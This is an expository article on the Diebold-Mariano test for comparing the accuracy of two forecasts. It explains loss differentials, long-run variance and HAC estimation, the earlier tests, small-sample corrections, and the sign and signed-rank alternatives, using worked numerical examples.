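# Testing whether two forecasts are equally accurate: the Diebold-Mariano approach and its assumptions on loss differentials

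## Forecast losses and the question the tests answer

A test of equal predictive ability is a statistical procedure for judging whether one of two forecasts of the same quantity is more accurate, or whether the difference in their past accuracy could be due to chance. Economists use these tests to compare forecasts of inflation, exchange rates and interest rates, and researchers who forecast wind speeds or share prices with machine learning now use them too. The usual choice is the test that Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*.

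Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, uses US inflation forecasts to illustrate the problem. One series comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. If the survey had a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bond market one of 1.92 over the same periods, the survey would be more accurate in that sample. But even if two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, one will almost always have a lower error in a finite sample, just as one of two fair coins will usually show more heads after a hundred tosses. The question is whether the survey is more accurate in the long run or was lucky over these periods.

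### Loss and the loss differential

Whether two forecasts are equally accurate depends on the choice of loss, a number that measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known. If $y_t$ is the outcome in period $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast and $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ is the error, then squared loss is $e_t^2$, absolute loss is $|e_t|$, and absolute percentage loss is $|e_t / y_t|$. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports that academics favour squared error, while percentage error is very common in business, presumably because firms forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. A loss need not depend on the error alone. A trader may care only whether the forecast got the direction of a price change right, and Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, argue that the appropriate loss is the one the user of the forecast faces.

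With a loss $L$ chosen, the loss differential is forecast 1's loss minus forecast 2's loss:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t}).$$

A positive $d_t$ means that forecast 1 did worse in period $t$. The null hypothesis of equal predictive ability is $E[d_t] = 0$, where the expectation is over all possible histories. We observe only one history, so we can compute the average $\bar d$ over its $T$ periods but not the expectation itself.

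Which forecast is more accurate can depend on the loss function. Suppose that over four periods forecast 1 always misses by 2, while forecast 2 misses by 1 three times and then by 4. Forecast 2 has the lower mean absolute error (1.75 versus 2), but forecast 1 has the lower mean squared error (4 versus 4.75).

| Period | Error of forecast 1 | Error of forecast 2 | $d_t$, squared loss | $d_t$, absolute loss |
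|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −12 | −2 |
| Average | | | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Under squared loss forecast 1 is ahead, because squaring makes the single large miss very expensive. Under absolute loss forecast 2 is ahead.

Such reversals can persist however long the record is. Take an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, so that its median is 0 and its mean is 3. Always forecasting 0 gives an expected squared loss of 30 and an expected absolute loss of 3. Always forecasting 3 gives an expected squared loss of 21 and an expected absolute loss of 4.2. Each forecast is better under one of the losses because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) therefore calls it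 incoherent to judge by absolute error a forecaster who was aiming at the mean, since she would have reported a different number had she known how she would be judged.

Agreeing to forecast the mean still does not determine which loss to use. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) points out that the mean is the optimal forecast under a continuum of losses, and that the ranking of two forecasts can differ among them. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, for instance, forecasters minimize both expected squared error and expected negative log likelihood by reporting the probability they believe, but the two losses penalize a confident mistake to different degrees. A researcher who tries several losses and reports the most flattering result is choosing the null hypothesis after seeing the results. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing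 the loss before looking at the data and telling the forecasters what it is.

### How far an average can stray by luck

In the inflation example the average differential is $1.80 - 1.92 = -0.12$, which favours the survey. Whether this difference is large depends on how much the average would vary from one stretch of history to another. If the differentials in different periods were uncorrelated, the variance of $\bar d$ would be the variance of a single differential divided by $T$.

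Usually they are correlated. Somebody who forecasts inflation a year ahead, every month, has issued twelve forecasts before the first outcome arrives, and one oil shock can spoil all twelve. Even the best possible forecasts have this property: Luger (2004), in *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, notes that the errors of optimal forecasts made $h$ periods ahead follow a moving average of order $h-1$, which means that errors fewer than $h$ periods apart can share shocks. Let $\gamma_k$ be the covariance between differentials $k$ periods apart, and suppose that it depends on nothing but $k$. There are $T-k$ pairs of periods at distance $k$, and each pair enters the variance of the average twice, so

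$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\gamma_k\right] \approx \frac{1}{T}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k\right].$$

The last bracket is the long-run variance, which is the variance plus twice the sum of all the autocovariances. It roughly measures how noisy each period's evidence is, after allowing for the partial overlap in evidence between neighbouring periods.

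Correcting for autocorrelation can change the test's conclusion. Diebold's example gives no sample size, so suppose there are 100 periods and the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, the standard error of the average is 0.05, and −0.12 is 2.4 standard errors below zero, beyond the conventional 5 per cent threshold of 1.96. If instead the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring periods, 0.25 at two periods' distance, and so on, halving each time, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. The standard error rises to about 0.087, and the same average is only 1.4 standard errors below zero. Diebold and Lopez warn that even weak correlation matters because the terms add up. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring periods, 0.04 at two periods' distance, and so on makes the long-run variance 1.5 times the ordinary variance.

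Two models can therefore reduce average loss by the same amount and yet offer evidence of different strength. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) interprets the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which is the average differential divided by its estimated standard error, as giving more weight to gains that are steady from period to period than to gains that come in long runs. Because the autocovariances are unknown in practice, researchers must estimate the long-run variance with a HAC estimator, which allows for heteroskedasticity (a variance that changes over time) and autocorrelation.

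The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis. A test at the 5 per cent level should have a size of 5 per cent, and an oversized test too often finds a difference between equally accurate forecasts. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null. Power depends on how large the true difference in accuracy is, and a test with low power often misses real differences. In *Finite-sample properties of tests for forecast equivalence*, Clark simulated the common tests and found somewhat inflated size and modest or even low power.

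Low power makes a failure to reject hard to interpret. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days the naive forecast had the lower squared error, but the test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15 were too small to reject equal accuracy. The paper attributes this to low power rather than concluding that the networks are as accurate as the naive forecast. That caution is right, but a failure to reject does not by itself establish low power, and a confidence interval is more informative. For a statistic of 1.35, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.45 to 2.45 times the observed gap in squared error. The networks might therefore be somewhat more accurate than the naive forecast, or trail it by more than twice the observed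 gap.

### The tests before 1995

Earlier tests relied on restrictive assumptions about the forecast errors themselves. If loss is quadratic and both forecasts have errors with mean zero, equal expected loss means equal error variance, which can be tested by comparing the ratio of the two sample variances with the F distribution. This test is exact if the errors are normal, uncorrelated over time and uncorrelated between the two forecasts. The last condition is very unlikely to hold, because people who forecast the same variable, such as inflation, are surprised by the same events.

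Morgan found a way round it in 1939, in work on the variances of two correlated normal variables, and Granger and Newbold brought it to forecasting in the 1970s. Let $x_t = e_{1t} - e_{2t}$ and $y_t = e_{1t} + e_{2t}$ (this $y_t$ is a sum of errors, no longer the outcome). Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_t, y_t) = \mathrm{var}(e_{1t}) - \mathrm{var}(e_{2t}).$$

The covariance between the two forecasts' errors cancels out, so the error variances are equal exactly when the difference and the sum of the errors are uncorrelated. One can test this with their sample correlation $r$. Under the null, $r\sqrt{T-2}/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ follows a $t$ distribution with $T-2$ degrees of freedom. McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, gives the equivalent regression of $x_t$ on a constant and $y_t$, where the null is a zero slope. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee used a method of this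 kind in 1980 to study whether advertising spending helps predict consumption.

The Morgan-Granger-Newbold test still needs unbiased, normal errors with no correlation over time. The requirement of no bias matters because mean squared error is the error variance plus the squared bias, and the covariance of $x_t$ and $y_t$ does not include the bias. Suppose two forecasts both have an error variance of 1, but one is unbiased and the other is off by 1 on average. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 2, yet the covariance is zero. Ashley (2003) recalls that actual forecast errors are typically biased and correlated both over time and with each other, and that this led him and his co-authors to develop the idea further.

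Meese and Rogoff (1985), in *Was It Real?*, relaxed the condition on correlation over time. They were comparing economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, the forecast of no change, and in their earlier studies they had been able to test formally only forecasts one month ahead, which do not overlap. For forecasts $k$ months ahead they kept the covariance of $x_t$ and $y_t$ but divided it by $\sqrt{\hat B / T}$, with

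$$\hat B = \sum_{s=-(k-1)}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{|s|}{T}\right)\left[\hat\gamma_{xx}(s)\,\hat\gamma_{yy}(s) + \hat\gamma_{xy}(s)\,\hat\gamma_{yx}(s)\right],$$

where $\hat\gamma_{xy}(s)$ is the estimated covariance between $x_t$ and $y_{t-s}$, and likewise for the others. In large samples the ratio is approximately standard normal under the null. This version assumes normal errors. A second version does without normality, and in their data the two led to the same conclusions. Among the models of nominal exchange rates, several beat the random walk between November 1980 and June 1984, but only for the dollar/yen rate did the advantage come near statistical significance.

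They acknowledged that the new test assumed zero-mean errors and that they had not checked it in simulations. Forecasts many months ahead are typically biased, and more so as the horizon lengthens, so the zero-mean assumption was least credible at long horizons, where the test was most useful.

| Test | Loss | Zero-mean errors | Normal errors | No correlation over time | No correlation between the two forecasts' errors |
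|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | Squared | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Morgan-Granger-Newbold | Squared | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Meese and Rogoff | Squared | Needed | Needed in one version | Not needed | Not needed |

Diebold and Lopez describe a 1987 test by Stekler, who instead ranked the competing forecasts in each period and tested whether their total ranks differed by more than chance allows. In the four-period example above, forecast 2 ranks first in three of the four periods under both squared and absolute error, so the choice between those losses doesn't affect the result. But the ranks omit the fact that forecast 2's one bad miss was twice as large as any of its rival's errors. Unless modified, the test also requires rankings that are independent over time.

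The product $x_t y_t$ in these tests equals $e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$, which is the loss differential under squared loss. When the errors have zero mean, Morgan's covariance therefore equals the average loss differential, and the second version of the Meese-Rogoff test in effect estimates the differential's long-run variance. The Diebold-Mariano test, which replaced these tests, uses the differential directly. The loss need not be quadratic or even symmetric, and the errors may be biased, non-normal, and correlated both over time and with each other.

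### Forecasts, models and methods

So far a forecast has meant a number that somebody issued. Researchers also use these tests to compare models and methods, and the three are easy to confuse. A model is an equation with parameters, such as "inflation next month is a constant plus a fraction of inflation this month". A method is a model together with the procedure that estimates its parameters and the window of data used to estimate them. The same equation fitted to the last five years and to the last fifty therefore counts as two methods.

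A better model can produce worse forecasts when its parameters have to be estimated. Suppose a series fluctuates independently around a mean of 0.1 with a variance of 1. Model A always predicts zero, and model B predicts a constant. At the true value of the constant, B has an expected squared error of 1 and A has one of 1.01, so B is the better model. But if the forecaster estimates the constant by averaging the last $R$ observations, B's expected squared error rises to $1 + 1/R$. With 50 observations that is 1.02, and B's forecasts are less accurate than A's. With 200 it is 1.005, and they are more accurate. With 100 the two are equally accurate, so the null of equal predictive ability is true of the forecasting methods even though B is the better model.

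The assumptions needed therefore depend on what is being compared. For two sets of issued forecasts, an assumption about the loss differentials is enough, whether the forecasts came from an equation, a survey or a hunch. Comparing models means comparing their accuracy at parameter values that nobody observes, so the test has to account for estimation error, as West's extension does, and this requires assumptions about the models and the estimators. When methods are compared, estimation error counts as part of their performance, and the assumptions concern the data window as well as the series. Diebold insists that he and Mariano designed their test for forecasts and that much of the later literature misused it on models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that there are too few judgmental forecasts to account for the test's success.

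All of this extends to panels, which have forecasts for $n$ units, such as countries or firms, in each of $T$ periods. For example, *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) pooled the errors from several South African wind stations into a single test. A storm that crosses several stations can cause errors in all their forecasts at once, so a panel test must also account for dependence between units, either by leaving its form unspecified or by attributing it to common factors.

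## The Diebold-Mariano test and its single assumption

Diebold and Mariano placed a single condition on the loss differential, whereas tests before 1995 placed conditions on the forecast errors. They assumed nothing about where the forecasts came from. They wrote the paper in the summer of 1991, while Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Diebold recalls that *Econometrica* kept it for a long time and then rejected it with a quarter-page report, whose writer could not see why anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and by August 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations on Google Scholar.

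### The assumption

Diebold assumes that for every period $t$,

$$E[d_t] = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(d_t, d_{t-k}) = \gamma_k, \qquad 0 < \mathrm{var}(d_t) = \gamma_0 < \infty.$$

In words, the loss differential has a constant mean, a positive and finite variance, and autocovariances that depend only on the distance $k$ between two periods. Such a series is covariance stationary, though the usual definition does not require a positive variance.

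The constant mean gives the null hypothesis a definite meaning. If forecast 1's expected loss were lower than forecast 2's by 1 until 2008 and higher by 1 afterwards, there would be no single expected differential to compare with zero. The condition on the autocovariances makes it possible to estimate a standard error. If the covariance between differentials is the same for every pair of neighbouring months, one can estimate it by averaging over all the pairs. Without that condition, the covariance between the differentials of March and April 2010 would have to be estimated from those two months alone, which happened only once.

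Requiring a positive variance rules out two forecasts whose losses always differ by the same amount. Requiring a finite variance limits how heavy the tails of the errors can be, and how strict the limit is depends on the loss. Under squared loss, $d_t$ contains squared errors, so its variance involves the fourth powers of the errors. Suppose the two forecasts have independent errors that follow a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. These errors have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, so the assumption holds under absolute loss and fails under squared loss.

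### What the test does not assume

The assumption does not involve a forecasting model or an estimation procedure. A researcher can run the test with only two sets of forecasts and the actual outcomes, even if the model is a trade secret or, as Diebold notes of prediction markets, no model exists.

The loss function also need not have any particular shape. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991), the first version of the paper, already stressed this. For example, a shop might lose four times as much from each unit it runs short as from each unit it overstocks. Its loss is then $4e_t$ when demand exceeds the forecast and $|e_t|$ when demand falls short. The difference between two such losses is still a series with a mean, so the test applies to it just as it does to a difference between squared errors.

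The errors need not be normal, because the test relies on the approximate normality of an average over many periods. They need not be unbiased either, since any bias raises the forecaster's loss and so enters $d_t$. The Diebold-Mariano test can therefore detect differences due to bias alone, which the Morgan-Granger-Newbold test misses.

Correlation between the two forecasts' errors needs no separate treatment. The variance of the differential is

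$$\mathrm{var}(d_t) = \mathrm{var}(L_{1t}) + \mathrm{var}(L_{2t}) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(L_{1t}, L_{2t}),$$

where $L_{1t}$ and $L_{2t}$ are the two losses. Anyone who computes the variance from the $d_t$ themselves has already included the covariance. And a positive covariance makes the comparison more precise. If each loss has a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.9, the differential has a variance of 0.8, against 8 if the losses were uncorrelated. With no correlation over time, the standard error is then smaller by a factor of more than three.

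### Why covariance stationarity is not enough

Strictly speaking, Diebold's assumption does not guarantee that the test statistic has a standard normal limit, although he writes that it does. Let $Z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $d_t = Z$ in every period. Before the draw, each $d_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two of them have covariance 1, however far apart they are. All of Diebold's conditions therefore hold, and so does the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability. But the average of the differentials equals $Z$ however many periods there are. It never approaches its expectation of zero, because the periods after the first add no information.

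The problem also occurs in series that look ordinary, where it is harder to notice than in a perfectly constant series. Let $d_t = Z + u_t$, where the $u_t$ are independent standard normal noise and $Z$ is a single normal draw with mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. In any one history, the differentials fluctuate around the fixed level $Z$. Their variance around the sample average captures the noise but not the variation in $Z$ across histories, because $Z$ is the same in every period. The test statistic therefore has a variance of about $1 + 0.01T$ instead of 1. As the sample grows, a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the true null more often, about 17 per cent of the time with 100 periods and about 85 per cent with 10,000.

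The null hypothesis of equal predictive ability takes the expected loss differential over all possible histories, and over those neither forecaster has an advantage. Rejecting it is therefore an error, even though one forecaster really is better given the particular $Z$ that occurred. It is reasonable to want to know about that advantage, but testing for it requires a different null hypothesis, about the expected differential given $Z$.

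To exclude such cases, the dependence between distant periods has to fade. Mixing conditions make this exact. Take any event $A$ that concerns the differentials up to period $t$ and any event $B$ that concerns those from period $t+k$ onwards. If the past and the distant future were independent, the probability of both events would equal the product of their probabilities. Let $\alpha(k)$ be the largest possible gap between the two:

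$$\alpha(k) = \sup_{A,B}\,|P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)|.$$

The series is strongly mixing if $\alpha(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows. For the series that repeats one draw, let $A$ and $B$ be the events that the differential is positive at two dates $k$ periods apart. They occur together with probability 1/2 and the product of their probabilities is 1/4, so the gap is 1/4 for every $k$. If each $d_t$ depends only on independent shocks from the last $h$ periods, the gap is zero once $k$ reaches $h$. Central limit theorems for dependent series require $\alpha(k)$ to shrink at a minimum rate, which is higher when the tails are heavier.

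It is not enough to require that the autocovariances fade. Let $U$ be a single draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and let $d_t = \cos(tU)$. These differentials have mean 0 and variance 1/2 and are uncorrelated, yet one draw determines the entire series. For almost any value of $U$, the positive and negative terms keep cancelling, so their sum stays within fixed bounds however long the record is. The average is far closer to zero than the usual formula implies, and a test that divides by the ordinary standard error will almost never reject in a long record.

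Other statements of the test include a condition of this kind. Diebold and Lopez require the loss differential to be "covariance stationary, short-memory". *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), which presents a software package for these tests, lists stationarity, ergodicity and a positive long-run variance. Ergodicity means that averages over one long history converge to expectations. It rules out the repeated draw but does not by itself guarantee a normal limit.

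Diebold's assumption also does not guarantee that the long-run variance is positive, as the test requires. Suppose $d_t = u_t - u_{t-1}$, where the $u_t$ are independent with variance 1. The differential has variance 2 and first autocovariance −1, so its long-run variance is $2 - 2 = 0$. The sum of the differentials is just the last $u_t$ minus the one before the first period, so the average shrinks too fast for the usual approximation to apply.

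The test therefore requires covariance stationarity, weak dependence over time, and a positive long-run variance. All three conditions still concern one observable series, the loss differential.

### From the average to the test statistic

Write $\omega^2$ for the long-run variance, $\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k\geq1}\gamma_k$. Under these conditions the central limit theorem gives

$$\sqrt{T}\,(\bar d - \mu) \to N(0, \omega^2).$$

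The usual central limit theorem applies to independent observations. The proof for dependent observations reduces to that case by dividing the record into long blocks separated by short gaps. Dependence fades over a gap, so the block sums are almost independent and the usual theorem applies to them. The gaps can grow more slowly than the blocks, so they contain a negligible share of the periods in a long record. The sum over a block of $b$ periods has variance close to $b\,\omega^2$, so the limit contains the long-run variance $\omega^2$ rather than the ordinary variance.

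Under the null hypothesis $\mu = 0$, so $\sqrt{T}\,\bar d/\omega$ is approximately standard normal. The researcher does not know $\omega$, but can replace it with an estimate $\hat\omega$ that converges to it, and this leaves the limit unchanged:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}} \to N(0,1).$$

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects equal predictive ability when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the null is false, the statistic is centred near $\sqrt{T}\mu/\omega$, whose magnitude grows without limit as $T$ does, so the test will detect any fixed difference in accuracy if the record is long enough. Diebold and Lopez write $\omega^2$ as $2\pi$ times the spectral density of the loss differential at frequency zero.

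Diebold and Mariano estimated the long-run variance by adding up sample autocovariances, and for forecasts made $h$ periods ahead they recommended stopping at lag $h-1$:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d).$$

Errors from overlapping multi-step forecasts share shocks. If the shocks are independent and each affects only errors fewer than $h$ periods apart, the autocovariances of the loss differential are zero from lag $h$ onwards.

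This stopping rule is a convenience, not part of the assumption. The test allows any pattern of weak dependence that the estimator captures, and correlation can last longer than $h-1$ periods for ordinary reasons. If a forecaster is slow to correct mistakes, the errors will stay correlated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that even when the errors are uncorrelated, volatility clustering makes the loss differentials correlated at further lags. Large errors then tend to follow large errors, whatever their signs, and squared loss depends only on size. The rule can also include more lags than necessary. Diebold and Lopez note that overlap may affect both forecasts' errors alike, in which case the correlation can vanish from the difference between their losses.

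The same statistic comes out of a regression that has a constant and no explanatory variables:

$$d_t = \mu + u_t.$$

The least squares estimate of $\mu$ is $\bar d$. The residuals are therefore $d_t - \bar d$, and a HAC procedure computes the long-run variance from them. The $t$-statistic on the constant is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, provided the procedure uses the same lags and weights. Any econometrics package can run the test this way. Diebold observes that one can also add explanatory variables to the regression, such as a recession indicator, which leads to tests of conditional predictive ability.

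### An example with two-step forecasts

Suppose two forecasters have each issued 100 forecasts two periods ahead. The average loss differential is −0.12, in favour of forecast 1. The differentials have a sample variance of 1 and a first autocovariance of 0.3. A researcher who ignored the autocorrelation would compute a standard error of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ and a statistic of −1.20.

For two-step forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano rule includes one autocovariance, so the long-run variance is $1 + 2(0.3) = 1.6$. The standard error is $\sqrt{1.6/100} \approx 0.126$, and the statistic is about −0.95. The 95 per cent interval for the expected differential runs from −0.37 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with either a considerable advantage for forecast 1 or a smaller one for forecast 2.

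Running the regression with Newey-West standard errors and one lag gives a slightly different answer. The Newey-West estimator gives declining weights to the autocovariances, here 1/2 to the first, which yields a long-run variance of 1.3. The table compares these calculations and adds a small-sample correction.

| Treatment of autocorrelation | Long-run variance | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
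| Ignored | 1.00 | 0.100 | −1.20 |
| Newey-West, one lag | 1.30 | 0.114 | −1.05 |
| Diebold-Mariano, one lag | 1.60 | 0.126 | −0.95 |
| Diebold-Mariano, one lag, with small-sample correction | 1.65 | 0.128 | −0.93 |

None of the four statistics is close to 1.96. If the true expected differential were −0.12 and the true long-run variance 1.6, a test with 100 periods would reject the null only about 16 per cent of the time. With the same average and autocovariances, the uncorrected Diebold-Mariano statistic would need about 427 periods to reach the 5 per cent threshold.

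### The correction for short records

The correction in the last row is due to Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. They multiplied the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compared the result with the $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal. For $T = 100$ and $h = 2$ the factor is $\sqrt{0.9702} \approx 0.985$, which turns −0.949 into −0.934. The 5 per cent threshold rises from 1.96 to 1.98.

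The factor makes up for a downward bias in the estimated long-run variance. The researcher computes the autocovariances around the sample average $\bar d$, since the true mean is unknown, and the sample average always lies closer to the data. Suppose the differentials are in fact uncorrelated with variance $\sigma^2$. Then the squared deviation $(d_t - \bar d)^2$ has expectation $\sigma^2(1 - 1/T)$, slightly less than $\sigma^2$. The product of two deviations from different periods has expectation $-\sigma^2/T$, slightly less than zero. Adding up the terms of the estimator gives

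$$E[\hat\omega^2] = \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{1}{T} - \frac{2}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}.$$

The last fraction is the square of the correction factor, so the correction removes the bias of the variance estimate exactly if the differentials are uncorrelated and approximately if they are correlated. The bias grows with each autocovariance that the estimator includes. The factor is 0.85 for 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead and 0.66 for 16 forecasts made six periods ahead.

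Such a factor cannot help if the estimated variance is negative, which can happen because the estimator is a truncated sum. For two-step forecasts, the estimate is $\hat\gamma_0 + 2\hat\gamma_1$, which is negative whenever the first sample autocorrelation is below −0.5. The problem is worse at long horizons. Deviations from the sample average add up to zero, so an estimate that included all $T-1$ autocovariances would equal zero in every sample. As $h$ approaches $T$, the truncated sum gets close to zero and can easily be negative.

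Diebold and Mariano thought that negative variance estimates would be rare and suggested treating them as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects. But they based this view on simulations that went only two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts at longer horizons. For six-step forecasts, they found negative estimates in about 20 per cent of samples of 16 and in over 40 per cent of samples of 8. Counting every negative estimate as a rejection would, with 16 forecasts, be enough to make the test reject a true null about four times as often as it should. They also report that the simulations behind the 1997 correction mishandled negative estimates, which weakens that evidence for short records and long horizons, where the correction is largest. The problem also affects applied work, and they list four papers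 published between 2008 and 2014 that used the test on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more periods.

The weights in the Newey-West estimator guarantee that it is never negative, but the normal approximation still introduces error because it treats $\hat\omega$ as the true $\omega$, and $\hat\omega$ is noisy in a short record. Fixed-smoothing methods account for this noise. One of them, the fixed-$b$ method, treats the number of lags as a fixed share $b$ of the sample and raises the threshold as that share grows. Shin and Schor use about $1.3\sqrt{T}$ lags, which for 100 periods means 13 lags and a threshold of about 2.35 instead of 1.96.

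They compared the methods on simulated forecasts with equal expected loss. The table gives the percentage of samples in which a test at the 5 per cent level rejected equal accuracy, when the correlation between differentials does end at lag $h-1$.

| Test | $T=75$, $h=1$ | $T=75$, $h=12$ | $T=1{,}000$, $h=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 5.5 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.9 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
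| Fixed-$b$ | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

With 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, the original test rejects three times as often as it should, and the correction removes about half of the excess. The large-sample approximation is poor because the researcher has to estimate eleven autocovariances from 75 observations. With 1,000 observations, the distortion almost disappears. Neither the assumption on the loss differential nor the stopping rule causes the distortion, since the assumption holds in this design and the rule is right. In a second design, where the correlation lasts well beyond lag $h-1$, the rates at $T=75$ and $h=12$ are similar, at 16.0, 10.8 and 5.2 per cent.

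The choice of method can change the result on real data. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth in US output with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic is 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant and in favour of the survey. The fixed-$b$ statistic is 2.26, below its threshold of about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result, and the simulations support that advice for deciding whether to reject. But the result is weaker evidence that the survey was no better than a no-change forecast. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the original statistic is 4.85 and a fixed-smoothing test also rejects at the 5 per cent level, so a lack of power may well explain the failure to reject over the ten years.

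### Sign and signed-rank tests

Diebold and Mariano also proposed tests that are exact in samples of any size, and these replace the assumption on the loss differential with different ones. The sign test counts the periods in which forecast 1 had the larger loss:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(d_t > 0).$$

If the differentials are independent over time and each is as likely to be positive as negative, $S$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $T$ tosses of a fair coin. This holds even if the differentials have infinite variance or their distribution changes from period to period, and there is no long-run variance to estimate. In large samples, $(S - T/2)/\sqrt{T/4}$ is approximately standard normal. For example, $S = 60$ and $T = 100$ give a statistic of 2.0.

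The signed-rank test, which goes back to Wilcoxon, also uses the sizes of the differentials. One ranks them by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to $T$ for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(d_t > 0)\,\mathrm{rank}(|d_t|).$$

Under the null hypothesis, $W$ has mean $T(T+1)/4$ and variance $T(T+1)(2T+1)/24$. This test also requires independence, and each differential's distribution must be symmetric about zero. When symmetry holds, the signed-rank test can be more powerful than the sign test.

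Diebold and Lopez point out that the sign test has a slightly different null hypothesis from the Diebold-Mariano test. Its null is that the median loss differential is zero, which means each forecast is equally likely to have the smaller loss in a given period. The difference matters a lot when losses are skewed. Suppose $d_t$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2. The expected differential is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so the two forecasts have equal expected loss. But in 100 periods forecast 2 will have the smaller loss about 80 times, and the sign statistic will be around 6.

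The signed-rank test also fails here because the distribution is not symmetric. In a typical sample, the 80 small positive differentials share the ranks from 1 to 80, which sum to 3,240. Under the null, the expected sum is 2,525 with a standard deviation of about 291, so the standardized statistic is roughly 2.5. It would be a mistake to read either rejection as evidence of unequal expected loss.

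Symmetry holds in some natural cases. Diebold and Lopez give the example of two losses whose distributions differ at most by a shift in location. The signed-rank test then has the same null hypothesis as the Diebold-Mariano test. Diebold and Lopez regard symmetry as something the researcher can check empirically.

Independence is less likely to hold, because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap. Diebold and Lopez suggest splitting the loss differentials into $h$ series, each containing every $h$-th differential. If differentials at least $h$ periods apart are independent, so are the observations within each series. One tests each series at level $\alpha/h$ and rejects the overall null if any test rejects. Bonferroni's inequality then limits the probability of a false rejection to at most $\alpha$.

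The test can lose much of its power. For example, ten years of monthly forecasts, each made a year ahead, split into twelve series of ten differentials, one for each calendar month. Each series is tested at a level of $0.05/12$, or about 0.4 per cent. If one forecast has the smaller loss in nine of the ten years, the two-sided p-value is about 2 per cent, which is too large to reject the null. The sign test can therefore reject only if, in at least one calendar month, the same forecast had the smaller loss in all ten years. Diebold and Lopez's alternative is to test just one of the twelve series at the full 5 per cent level. Nine years out of ten are then enough to reject, but the test ignores eleven twelfths of the record.

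## When the assumption on the loss differential holds and when it fails

Diebold concedes that loss differentials are probably never exactly covariance stationary. A model re-estimated on a growing sample, for instance, produces non-stationary differentials, though he thinks the effect may be small. He defends covariance stationarity as a useful approximation, mainly because forecasters try to remove anything predictable from their errors, non-stationary parts that remain may cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other, and researchers can check the differentials of any particular pair of forecasts.

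### Good forecasters can have unstable differentials

Suppose a forecaster's errors followed a random walk, a series that adds an independent shock each period and does not settle around a fixed level. Her last error would be the best prediction of her next one, so she could greatly improve her forecasts by adding that error to them. Diebold therefore regards such errors as an extreme case. Under squared loss, an optimal forecast has uncorrelated one-step errors, and he infers that the loss differentials will also be stationary and unpredictable.

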